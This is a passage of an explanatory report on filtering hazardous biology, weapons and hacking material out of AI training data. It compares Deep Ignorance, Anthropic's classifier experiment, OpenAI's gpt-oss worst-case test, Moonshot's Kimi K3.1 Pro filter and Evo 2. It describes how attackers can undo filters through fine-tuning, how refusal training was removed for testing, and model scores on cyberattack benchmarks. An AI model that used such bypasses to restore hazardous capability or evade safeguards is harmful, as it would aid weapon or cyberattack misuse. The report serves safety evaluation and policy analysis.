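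This estimate probably understates the cost of fully reversing the filtering, because the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one at the end of those runs. But an attacker who could afford $50 could probably afford several times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more.

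They expected the data to be a greater obstacle. Based on the cost of making WMDP, they thought that gathering good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Some people who might want to misuse a model don't know how to fine-tune one.

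The filter therefore works best against people who have a computer but little knowledge of biology. It does much less to stop experts or well-funded groups, who could choose the papers themselves. It is still worthwhile, since biosecurity researchers worry a good deal about novices using a model to do something they could not do alone.

### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, worried that the paper had been too optimistic. He still thought it showed that filtering could keep a model from learning a subject. In hindsight, he would have emphasized more strongly that filtering fails to protect open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or give them the missing text.

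Both weaknesses were already in the paper, so O'Brien mostly changed his mind about how much they matter. In summer 2025 he thought of language models mainly as chatbots, and it seemed reasonable that a model would add little for someone who could find and read the papers. A year later, models were working as agents for hours at a time. O'Brien can write code, but he still found it enormously helpful to have agents run his experiments. Similarly, a model could be very useful to an attacker who already has the right papers, because it could do much of the work of applying them.

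This undermines the footnote about search tools more than it undermines the experimental results. If a model is dangerous mainly because of the work it can do rather than the facts it has memorized, removing those facts leaves most of the danger. O'Brien now thinks open-weight models need safeguards that survive fine-tuning and stop the models from reasoning about a hazardous subject even when the user supplies the facts. Nobody yet knows how to build these, and he worries that companies will treat filtering as a solution in the meantime.

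He may be too hard on the original paper, which described filtering as one of several layers of defence and tested its own method against attacks that defeated it. The Oxford announcement deserves the criticism more, because it presented resistance to fine-tuning as the main result and did not mention that the models could use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

### What the team released, and who has used it

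O'Brien and colleagues published the code for the filter and the tests, 18 models that combine different filters and safeguards, and the datasets they used for pretraining and mid-training. They withheld what they call "our dataset of filtered pretraining data" out of caution. As with LAION-5B, a cleaned version could have revealed what had been removed.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used the strongly filtered model to trace which tokens in the gated papers teach a model to answer WMDP questions. Removing the most influential tenth of the tokens impaired the model's learning about 20 times as much as removing a random tenth. A corpus compiler could use this technique to design a filter that targets the most influential text and spares more harmless biology.

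No widely used open corpus appears to have adopted the filter. The pipelines for Olmo 3, CuraWeb and Beam all came out after the experiment, and none includes the filter. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the experiment, also worked on the Common Pile, which has no such filter either.

After this experiment, compilers can no longer claim that such filtering is impossible or ruins a model, but they still have little reason to do it. A compiler who used the strong filter would lose one document in twelve, disappoint some biologists and gain nothing on the benchmarks used to compare corpora. The public would benefit, but only if labs chose the filtered corpus over an unfiltered one. For now, a lab that wants to train on open text without this material has to run the filter itself.

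## Anthropic and OpenAI: filtering inside the lab

A lab that filters its own training data has an advantage over the parties before it in the chain because it can run the filter on everything it has collected. It can catch the virology paper whether the text came from Common Crawl, the lab's own crawler or a private dataset. Two large labs reported this kind of filtering in August 2025, the same month O'Brien and colleagues published Deep Ignorance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an experiment, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a filter it had used for models it was releasing.

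### Anthropic's classifiers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from Anthropic's pretraining data. The team filtered the data before training because methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often leave some of it behind or damage the model's other abilities.

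The team tried six ways of recognising the text, which fall into five types.

| Method | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text | Low enough to scan the whole corpus |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, checks the document against written rules | Too high to scan the whole corpus |
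| Comparing predictions | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet predict the text, one of them specialised in harmful material | Also high |
| FastText | A simple program looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words | Far lower than the small language model |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely the text uses names from a list of hazards | Lowest |

Comparing predictions works because a model trained on weapons texts predicts similar texts better. If it predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably contains the same kind of material.

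Anthropic had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, the broad academic test. A version of the model that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the test of proxy knowledge.

The team then calculated an F1 score for every method except name matching, which targets only part of the harmful material. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and recall (*R*) is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a low value for either measure pulls the score down. Anthropic's prompted classifier scored 0.96 and its fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. By comparison, the language model in Microsoft's audit of toxic pages would score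 0.83.

### A good score on the wrong documents

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with the small fine-tuned classifier. The team also tried combining that classifier with name matching and, separately, with the prompted classifier as a second step. It then pretrained models on the filtered text to see what they learned.

Name matching made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents that name matching flagged. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter ineffective. Models trained on the text filtered in two steps did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

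Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations, both plausible. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, and harm may be too subtle to define in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. In the synthetic test, a classifier only had to distinguish answers about weapons from answers to ordinary science questions. Nothing in the test resembled the virology paper, which is ordinary science but possibly also useful to an attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the documents it had to classify, which may have made the task unusually easy.

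A high F1 score can also mislead because harmful text is rare in a real corpus. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 0.94. In a million web pages of which a thousand are harmful, it would flag 940 harmful pages and about 60,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in sixty flagged pages would be harmful.

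A filter can succeed despite a low score. The Deep Ignorance blocklist would score only about 0.61 on its own test documents, but it worked well alone because it missed little hazardous content and the team could do without the harmless documents it removed.

Anthropic's result suggests a risk for compilers who want to filter hazards by describing them to a language model, as they could with the method behind Atlantic-CC. The written rules might seem to work very well on examples but fail on the web, and the compiler would not find out without training a model.

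### A third of a small number

For the main result, Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on unfiltered text and one on text that the fine-tuned classifier had filtered. At the cut-off the team selected, accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it.

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the filtered model scored 5.8 points above it. The 33% reduction that Anthropic announced is the 2.9-point difference divided by 8.7. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be from about 25% to 40%.

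The filtered model did not do significantly worse on prose, code, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics varied erratically with the filter's cut-off. Because Anthropic had a proper unfiltered model for comparison, this is good evidence that a lab can make a model worse at hazardous questions without noticeably harming its other abilities.

But even the unfiltered model could answer only about 12% of the questions after the usual correction for guessing, compared with about 8% for the filtered model. Some recent open-weight models can answer more than 70% of the biology questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would limit the knowledge of a model that learns far more from each document. The unfiltered model in Deep Ignorance had more knowledge, and the strong filter there cut its score above chance by nearly half.

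The one-third reduction is also an uncertain measure of lost knowledge. A filter can't remove a model's ability to guess WMDP answers from clues in the options. If part of the remaining 5.8 points comes from such clues, the filter removed more than a third of the real knowledge. WMDP also has no radiological or nuclear questions, so it could not measure the filter's effect on knowledge of those subjects.

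Anthropic left fine-tuning to future work, along with whether a user could restore the knowledge by supplying it in a prompt. The team did not report how much text the filter removed. It checked samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the filter's target, but this kind of check can't show what the filter missed. The team also did not say whether it had filtered the training data of any Claude model that people use.

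### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for these two open-weight models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and gives no further detail about how they work.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling gives a dataset less weight in training without judging each document. If the virology paper were in one of those datasets and got past the filter, the model might still be trained on it, though perhaps less often.

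### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing the larger model, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. To find out, it trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, far more than the roughly $50 that one fine-tuning run cost in Deep Ignorance.

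OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach this level, or the corresponding one for computer security. The altered model did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had also placed below the threshold, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on average on outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

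OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other companies and found that on most tests at least one of them already performed nearly as well. OpenAI gave those models no extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers, and OpenAI showed them an early draft and some unpublished details of the training data. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. The review makes the worst-case test more credible than most company testing, but it covered the further training and not the filter.

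### Little sign that the filter mattered

The worst-case test evaluates the finished model and does not show whether filtering made it safer. To find out, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After similar training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well, and the team concluded that the filtering had no substantial effect.

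The team saw a possible benefit in this, which is that attackers might not gain much by giving gpt-oss the missing biology text. But that would be unsurprising if leaving the text out had so little effect on the model in the first place.

This is much less encouraging than Deep Ignorance, where filtering clearly reduced what otherwise identical models knew. One likely reason is that OpenAI filtered less thoroughly. Halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, whereas the Deep Ignorance blocklist removed every document that used enough of its terms. Scale may matter too. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, about 135 times as many as one Deep Ignorance model, and a model trained with that much compute may pick up the same facts from text that no filter would flag.

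OpenAI's biology tests also differ from Anthropic's. They depend partly on reasoning, and OpenAI ran several of them with a web browser available, so the models could look up what a filter had removed from the training data.

OpenAI's comparison is weak evidence, however. The two models differ in many ways besides their biology data, and o4-mini may have had the GPT-4o filters as well. If so, the comparison measures only the effect of halving some datasets and provides almost no evidence about the filters. OpenAI could have measured the filters' effect by training a second gpt-oss without them, as Anthropic did with its smaller models, but that would have been very expensive.

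OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss relies mostly on the model's limited capability and very little on the filter. Two days after that release, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it was treating its new main reasoning model as High capability in biology as a precaution. A company that wanted to release an equally capable model openly could not use the same argument, and would need safeguards that actually reduced the model's capability.

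### What developers disclose

The labs have said less about hazard filters since then, at least in the general descriptions of training data they publish with their models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". That phrase could refer to classifiers that detect weapons content, pornography or bad grammar.

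Google is more specific about other kinds of harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes safety filtering and names pornographic content, violent content and child sexual abuse material. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers readers to the earlier card for its data processing.

The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form completed under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI lists Common Crawl, its own crawler and private datasets as sources, and says it filtered the data for safety. It mentions keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers as possible ways of removing illegal content. Any of these could also find hazardous biology, but this part of the form covers only illegal content, and the virology paper is legal. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional final field for other information about data processing.

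The table covers what each developer states where it describes its training data or its filtering work.

| Developer and model | Filter | Stated target | Amount removed | Comparison with an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI and partners, Deep Ignorance (2025) | Yes | Biological threats | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Yes |
| Anthropic, experimental models (2025) | Yes | CBRN weapons | Not given | Yes |
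| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | CBRN, especially biosecurity | Not given, though it roughly halved some biology datasets | Only a loose one, with o4-mini |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Yes | Personal data, harmful or sensitive content such as sexual content involving minors | Not given | None |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Yes | Pornographic, violent and child abuse material | Not given | None |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Yes | Not given | Not given | None |
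| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Yes | Illegal content, personal data, unspecified "safety" | Not given | None |
| Reflection AI, Beam (2026) | Yes | Sexual content, personal data | Not given for these | None |

OpenAI published the GPT-5 and gpt-oss cards in the same week, but mentioned its CBRN filter only in the gpt-oss card. It had built that filter for GPT-4o, a model it sells access to, so it could easily have used it for GPT-5 as well. Readers can't tell from the GPT-5 card whether it did.

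The two filters at the large labs that have a stated hazard target both cover weapons, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a similar filter for hacking. One difficulty is that hacking skill may not depend on a separate body of text. Anthropic attributes any hacking skill Claude Sonnet 5 has to the model's general capabilities, and a lab that sells coding assistants will not filter programming out of its training data.

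### Why a lab may prefer to keep the knowledge

A lab that keeps its weights private can screen requests and answers instead, and Anthropic has built its releases around this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and computer security. For the previous pair, Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted partners that defend critical software.

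This arrangement would make little sense if filtering had removed the relevant abilities, since both forms have the same weights. Anthropic evidently wants trusted users to have some of those abilities, so it has to keep whatever training text the abilities depend on. The vaccine researcher who needs the virology paper is better off under this arrangement if Anthropic approves their access.

Screening requests is also easier to correct than filtering pretraining data. When its safeguards blocked too much legitimate biology, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules for the classifier that screens requests, and retrained it. The rewriting took several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A lab that discovers a similar mistake in a pretraining filter would have to train the model on the missing text or start training again from scratch.

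Screening works only as long as the lab keeps control of the weights. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the screening. Filtering the pretraining data would still offer some protection after a theft, which is a good reason for a lab to do both.

### What outsiders cannot check

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, criticised the large labs when Deep Ignorance came out. She told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that they could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it".

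Outsiders can test the finished model, but they learn little about the filter that way. If Claude or ChatGPT declines a question about a dangerous virus, the reason could be missing knowledge, refusal training or a separate program that blocked the request. With gpt-oss, researchers can train away the refusals and test what remains, but they have no unfiltered version for comparison. If the model knows little virology, they can't tell whether the filter worked or the model would have learned little anyway.

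Outsiders also cannot check a lab's private filter for mistakes. It might remove half of all writing on vaccines, or miss every hazardous paper that is not in English, and only the lab could notice. Deep Ignorance, by contrast, gives examples of pages its filter wrongly rejected, such as the basketball article, so anyone can judge whether the cut-off is sensible.

Filtering inside the lab also leaves the source data unchanged. OpenAI trains on Common Crawl and filters its own copy, so the next lab to download the archive has to find the same hazardous documents again. A large company can do this, but a university group or small start-up probably lacks the money and expertise to test a filter properly. These smaller developers rely most on open corpora and are most likely to publish their weights.

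A lab could share its filtering results without publishing a list of dangerous papers. It could confidentially give the compiler of a corpus the addresses of the documents the lab removed, or it could release its classifier, as Microsoft did with HarmFormer. Releasing a classifier carries some risk, because an attacker could use it to search for hazardous text. EleutherAI and its partners accepted a similar risk when they published the code for their filter.

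### The reasons for secrecy

Biderman told Goldman, as the Deep Ignorance team had also explained, that labs are worried about competition and copyright. Both motives are plausible, because training data is one of the main ways labs differ, and a detailed description of it could help an author or publisher sue. The secrecy also extends well beyond hazardous content. Stanford CRFM grades developers on their openness, and its *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no points for disclosing the main sources of user data in its training.

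Security is a more respectable reason for withholding details. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that publishing their worst-case method might help attackers, and shared only an outline. Publishing a filter's term list might help them too.

None of these reasons applies to the most useful facts. A lab could state what share of its documents a hazard filter removed, and how much worse a filtered model did on a public test, without naming a source or a dangerous term. Anthropic published the drop in test performance in 2025 with no obvious harm to its business. A lab could show sensitive details to outside reviewers instead of publishing them. OpenAI has already given such reviewers unpublished information about its worst-case test, and it could let the same people examine its filters.

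Biderman was also tired of hearing that training data is too large for anyone to know what is in it, and singled out OpenAI for saying so. Anthropic's experiment is a good answer to that excuse, because a small classifier scanned the entire pretraining corpus.

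## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing cyberattack material

The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025 targeted weapons and did not cover hacking. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, reported that it had filtered for hacking by leaving security material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. It measured the effect and then published the model's weights. Few developers have been this open about a filter. The effect was small and may have been due to chance.

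Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which means Moonshot trained K3 much further, on tasks from hundreds of fields. The K3.1 Pro weights followed on 4 November, and anyone can download them from Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Where the skill came from

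The model steadily got better at finding and exploiting security flaws as the extra training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security content in its general mid-training data and a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and whatever led to success becomes more likely next time.

Maier says that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability emerged as a by-product of training on broad coding data. This is a little generous, because someone at Moonshot put security tasks into the training. Such tasks can serve defence as well as attack, but they still train the model to find flaws.

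Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The data it filtered was its own, from late in the model's development. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report, says Moonshot took the data out of "the training corpus", which could suggest a filter on web text like FineWeb's. Moonshot's filter didn't change Common Crawl or the corpora built from it. It also couldn't undo anything K3 had learned in its main pretraining run, and K3's weights were already public.

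A corpus compiler could not have done the reinforcement learning half of this work, because the lab chooses which tasks to include. A hacking task typically consists of some software, a goal and a way of checking the result. A lab could use such tasks to teach a model to hack even if the pretraining corpus contained no hacking material.

### A difference of two tasks

Moonshot measured the effect on a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. For each task, the model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual built-in defences switched on.

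Moonshot ran this test on the released model and on a version trained without the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the rival Chinese lab DeepSeek. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Solved | Failed | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
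|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The extra training raised K3's score by 47.7 points without the security data and would have raised it by 57.2 points with that data, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement.

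Even that may be reading too much into the numbers. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, although 42 or 63 tasks would fit too. If there were 21, the versions with and without the filter differed by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The released model's ten-task lead over K3 is much too large to be luck, so it is clearly far better at this kind of hacking than its predecessor, but it is unclear whether the filter made it any worse.

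An attacker can also make more than three attempts. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard and each attempt is independent. If a model fails a fraction *f* of tasks after three attempts, it fails any single attempt with probability *f*<sup>1/3</sup>, which is about 0.57 for the released model. Its chance of failing five times in a row would be 0.57<sup>5</sup>, or about 6%, so with five attempts it would beat the unfiltered model's three-attempt score. Real tasks vary in difficulty and a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they could still offset much of the filter's effect.

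### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

The model still solved 81% of the tasks. The filter may have missed a lot of security material, or the model may have learned to hack from ordinary programming. Maier's account supports the second explanation, which is plausible because attacking a program starts with much the same work as fixing a crash in it: reading unfamiliar code, figuring out how it handles unexpected input, and writing and running tests.

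K3.1 Pro is much better at coding than K3. The independent firm Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 13% and K3.1 Pro at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It would be surprising if a model improved that much at programming without also getting better at attacking software.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos model. According to 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert thinks open models are more likely to be able to learn Mythos's security skills from public coding data than abilities that depend on proprietary knowledge.

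Biology is different if O'Brien and colleagues are right that specific scientific facts come from a small subset of documents. Many of the facts an attacker needs about a program are in its own code, which Moonshot gives the model in its test. Filtering did little in Deep Ignorance once the prompt supplied the missing text, so it will probably do badly here too. A model can also run its attack, see at once whether it worked, and try again, while testing a laboratory method takes equipment and much more time.

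It is also hard to say what counts as security-related. A note explaining a bug fix shows attackers where the flaw was in older versions. A course on how programs use memory teaches basic computer science, but many attacks rely on the same knowledge. A program can't simply test whether a document teaches hacking, as it can with leaked passwords. Maier found no information about the training data in Moonshot's announcement, so readers can't tell what the company counted as security-related or how much it removed.

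Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text could tolerate labelling errors if the model had enough pretraining compute. But even perfect labels on every security document would not solve Moonshot's main problem. The coding tasks would remain, and the company sells a coding model.

### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis also ran security tests at the October launch. On one of them, CyberGym-E2E-AA, K3 scored 58% and K3.1 Pro scored 95%. On the firm's broader Cyber Index, the score rose from 41% to 64%. Like Moonshot's results, these indicate that the new model is much more capable. The firm ran the tests before the weights were public, so the scores apply to the downloadable model only if Moonshot was already serving the same version.

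K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the Cyber Index, ahead of a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model at 57%, but DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead on Moonshot's private test. If the private test has 21 tasks, DeepSeek's model led by a single task, which is weak evidence that Moonshot released the less dangerous model.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports government tests of K3, which the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran in July. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model that knows of a flaw can develop a complete attack. K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

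TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that K3 failed all 41 tasks that required running its own code through the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The best models in the comparison solved an average of 20. Since K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which also required running code of its choosing, Moonshot's test is probably easier. A score of 81% on it does not show that K3.1 Pro has caught up with the best closed models.

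Because the weights are public, outsiders can run the government tests on K3.1 Pro and compare the results with K3's. But as with gpt-oss, they have no unfiltered version of the same model to test, and publishing one would defeat the purpose of filtering. Moonshot could let a government institute test both versions privately.

### Was K3 filtered by accident?

None of the controlled filtering experiments described so far targeted hacking. K3 itself may provide some evidence, though nobody planned it as an experiment.

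The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was good at general tasks but poor at cyberattacks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with hacking, so its models' answers would contain little on the subject, and Anthropic would in effect have filtered K3's training data unintentionally.

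If so, leaving out examples of hacking can have a large effect, at least for a while. But the evidence for this is thin, because it depends on an accusation about how Moonshot trained the model, and K3's 13% on Terminal-Bench suggests a simpler explanation, that K3 was not yet very good at long practical tasks of any kind. The security firm Irregular, however, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models the firm had tested before, although in some runs it found promising leads and failed to turn them into a proven attack.

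Kimi K3.1 Pro, built on K3 three months later, was not held back as K3 had been. It solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks, even though the company had tried to leave security material out of the training data.

### Moonshot's rule for releasing weights

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It considers K3.1 Pro within this limit because the model remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. Stating a rule is good because outsiders can dispute it and hold the company to it.

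However, the rule is quite permissive. The limit rises whenever a closed lab releases a better model, so Moonshot could publish a model of any strength if it waited long enough. The rule also treats closed and open models as equally available to attackers. The American models in the government tests had their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. NIST found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in those tests. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one that blocks the request.

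Thinking Machines, an American lab that has also considered how to release open weights, set itself a stricter standard. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that staying behind the frontier of dangerous capability is important but not sufficient. The company mainly asked how much risk its models would add beyond that of open-weight models already available. K3.1 Pro is a closer call by this standard. Moonshot's own test suggests that DeepSeek's model already offered attackers about as much, but the Cyber Index suggests that K3.1 Pro offered them more.

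Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find security flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and it is unclear how the rules would apply to a general model that anyone abroad can download.

### Do defenders benefit?

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders. Organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old code that rarely gets a security review, and the company thinks these abilities should spread gradually. This argument is reasonable because a hospital or small business may be unable to pay specialists to inspect its old software, and may not want to send the code to another company's servers.

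The security researcher Joshua Saxe shares the concern about defenders but is much more worried about open weights. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that defenders have been denied Anthropic's most advanced model, which runs on servers where staff watch for misuse, while attackers can use open models that are nearly as good. Saxe expects an illegal market to develop in which sellers run such models for paying customers.

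That market would matter because K3.1 Pro is too large to run on an ordinary computer. Lambert estimates that running a model with 8 trillion parameters takes about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and costs about $10,000 a day. At the same ratio, K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 35 chips and cost about $3,500 a day. This would deter most amateurs from running it themselves, but not a well-funded criminal group, which could spread the cost across many customers.

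The argument about defenders is also hard to reconcile with the filter, because if hacking skill is useful for defence, removing it hurts defenders too. Moonshot could answer that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, while attackers need working attacks. That would be a good reason to filter only if the filter reduced the model's ability to produce working attacks more than its ability to find and fix flaws. The private test measures only working attacks, so to support this argument Moonshot would also have to show that the released model is still as good as the unfiltered one at finding and fixing flaws.

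### Training the skill back in

In describing the announcement, Maier mentions no test of whether further training restores what the filter removed. It very likely would, since training on modest amounts of text reversed the effects of much stronger filters in the medical experiments. An attacker would still need the hardware to train a very large model, which costs more than running one.

But an attacker who restored all of the lost capability would gain relatively little, since the unfiltered version solved only 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks. The greater danger is that someone could train the model specifically for hacking and make it better at hacking than the unfiltered version was. A worst-case test like the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss would be better evidence of the risk of releasing K3.1 Pro than the comparison Moonshot published. Without such a test, a company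 can more easily make the mistake O'Brien worries about and treat filtering as a solution.

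## Biological sequence databases and the models trained on them

Moonshot had trouble separating hacking from ordinary programming. Developers who train models on proteins and DNA have an easier job because their data comes from scientific databases that record which organism each sequence belongs to. They can use these labels to exclude most viral sequences.

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter. A genome model does the same with the four letters of DNA. By predicting hidden or upcoming letters during training, these models learn which sequences tend to occur in nature. Researchers use them to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to design new proteins. Pannu (2025), a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told a US House subcommittee that combining AI with large biological datasets could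 make it possible to design working biological parts. Somebody might be able to use the same ability to make a virus more dangerous.

### Who runs the databases

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs GenBank, a public archive of DNA sequences, and exchanges new entries daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan. Anyone can download the collection without an account, and the partners' shared policy forbids conditions on its use. Biologists deposit sequences there largely because journals require it.

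UniProt, the main database of proteins, takes most of its sequences from those archives. A consortium of European, Swiss and American institutes runs it under a licence that requires only credit. Many developers train on UniRef50, a version in which UniProt groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group. Meta used UniRef50 to train ESM-2, a popular family of protein models. According to *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories*, ESM-2's training data included the spike protein of the Covid-19 virus.

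The curators of these databases both compile and host them. They correct errors, merge duplicates and add notes on what a protein does. They built the collections for biologists to search, long before anyone trained large models on them, and they don't grade entries by how much each might help an attacker.

Some biological data is restricted for reasons other than security. GISAID, which collects genomes of influenza and Covid-19 viruses, requires users to identify themselves and agree not to pass the data on. These rules mainly ensure that laboratories get credit for the sequences they share. NIH committees review requests for human genetic data to protect patients' privacy. Biologists are therefore used to asking for access to certain data.

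### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2 is a genome model that the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, released with Stanford, Nvidia and others in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect only bacteria. Because anyone can download Evo 2, they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design human viruses.

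The team checked the result in three ways. First, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a sequence less well. A perfect model would score 1, and one that gave all four DNA letters equal chances would score 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded kind of virus. Second, its predictions did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. Third, when the team tried to get it to produce such proteins, the output was effectively random.

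These are good signs, but the team had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is unclear how well the model would have handled human viruses without the filter. Brixi and colleagues also warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

The developers also published the training data, with the viruses already removed. The risk that worried LAION, that people could identify removed material by comparing the filtered dataset with the original, hardly matters here because GenBank already lists the missing viruses.

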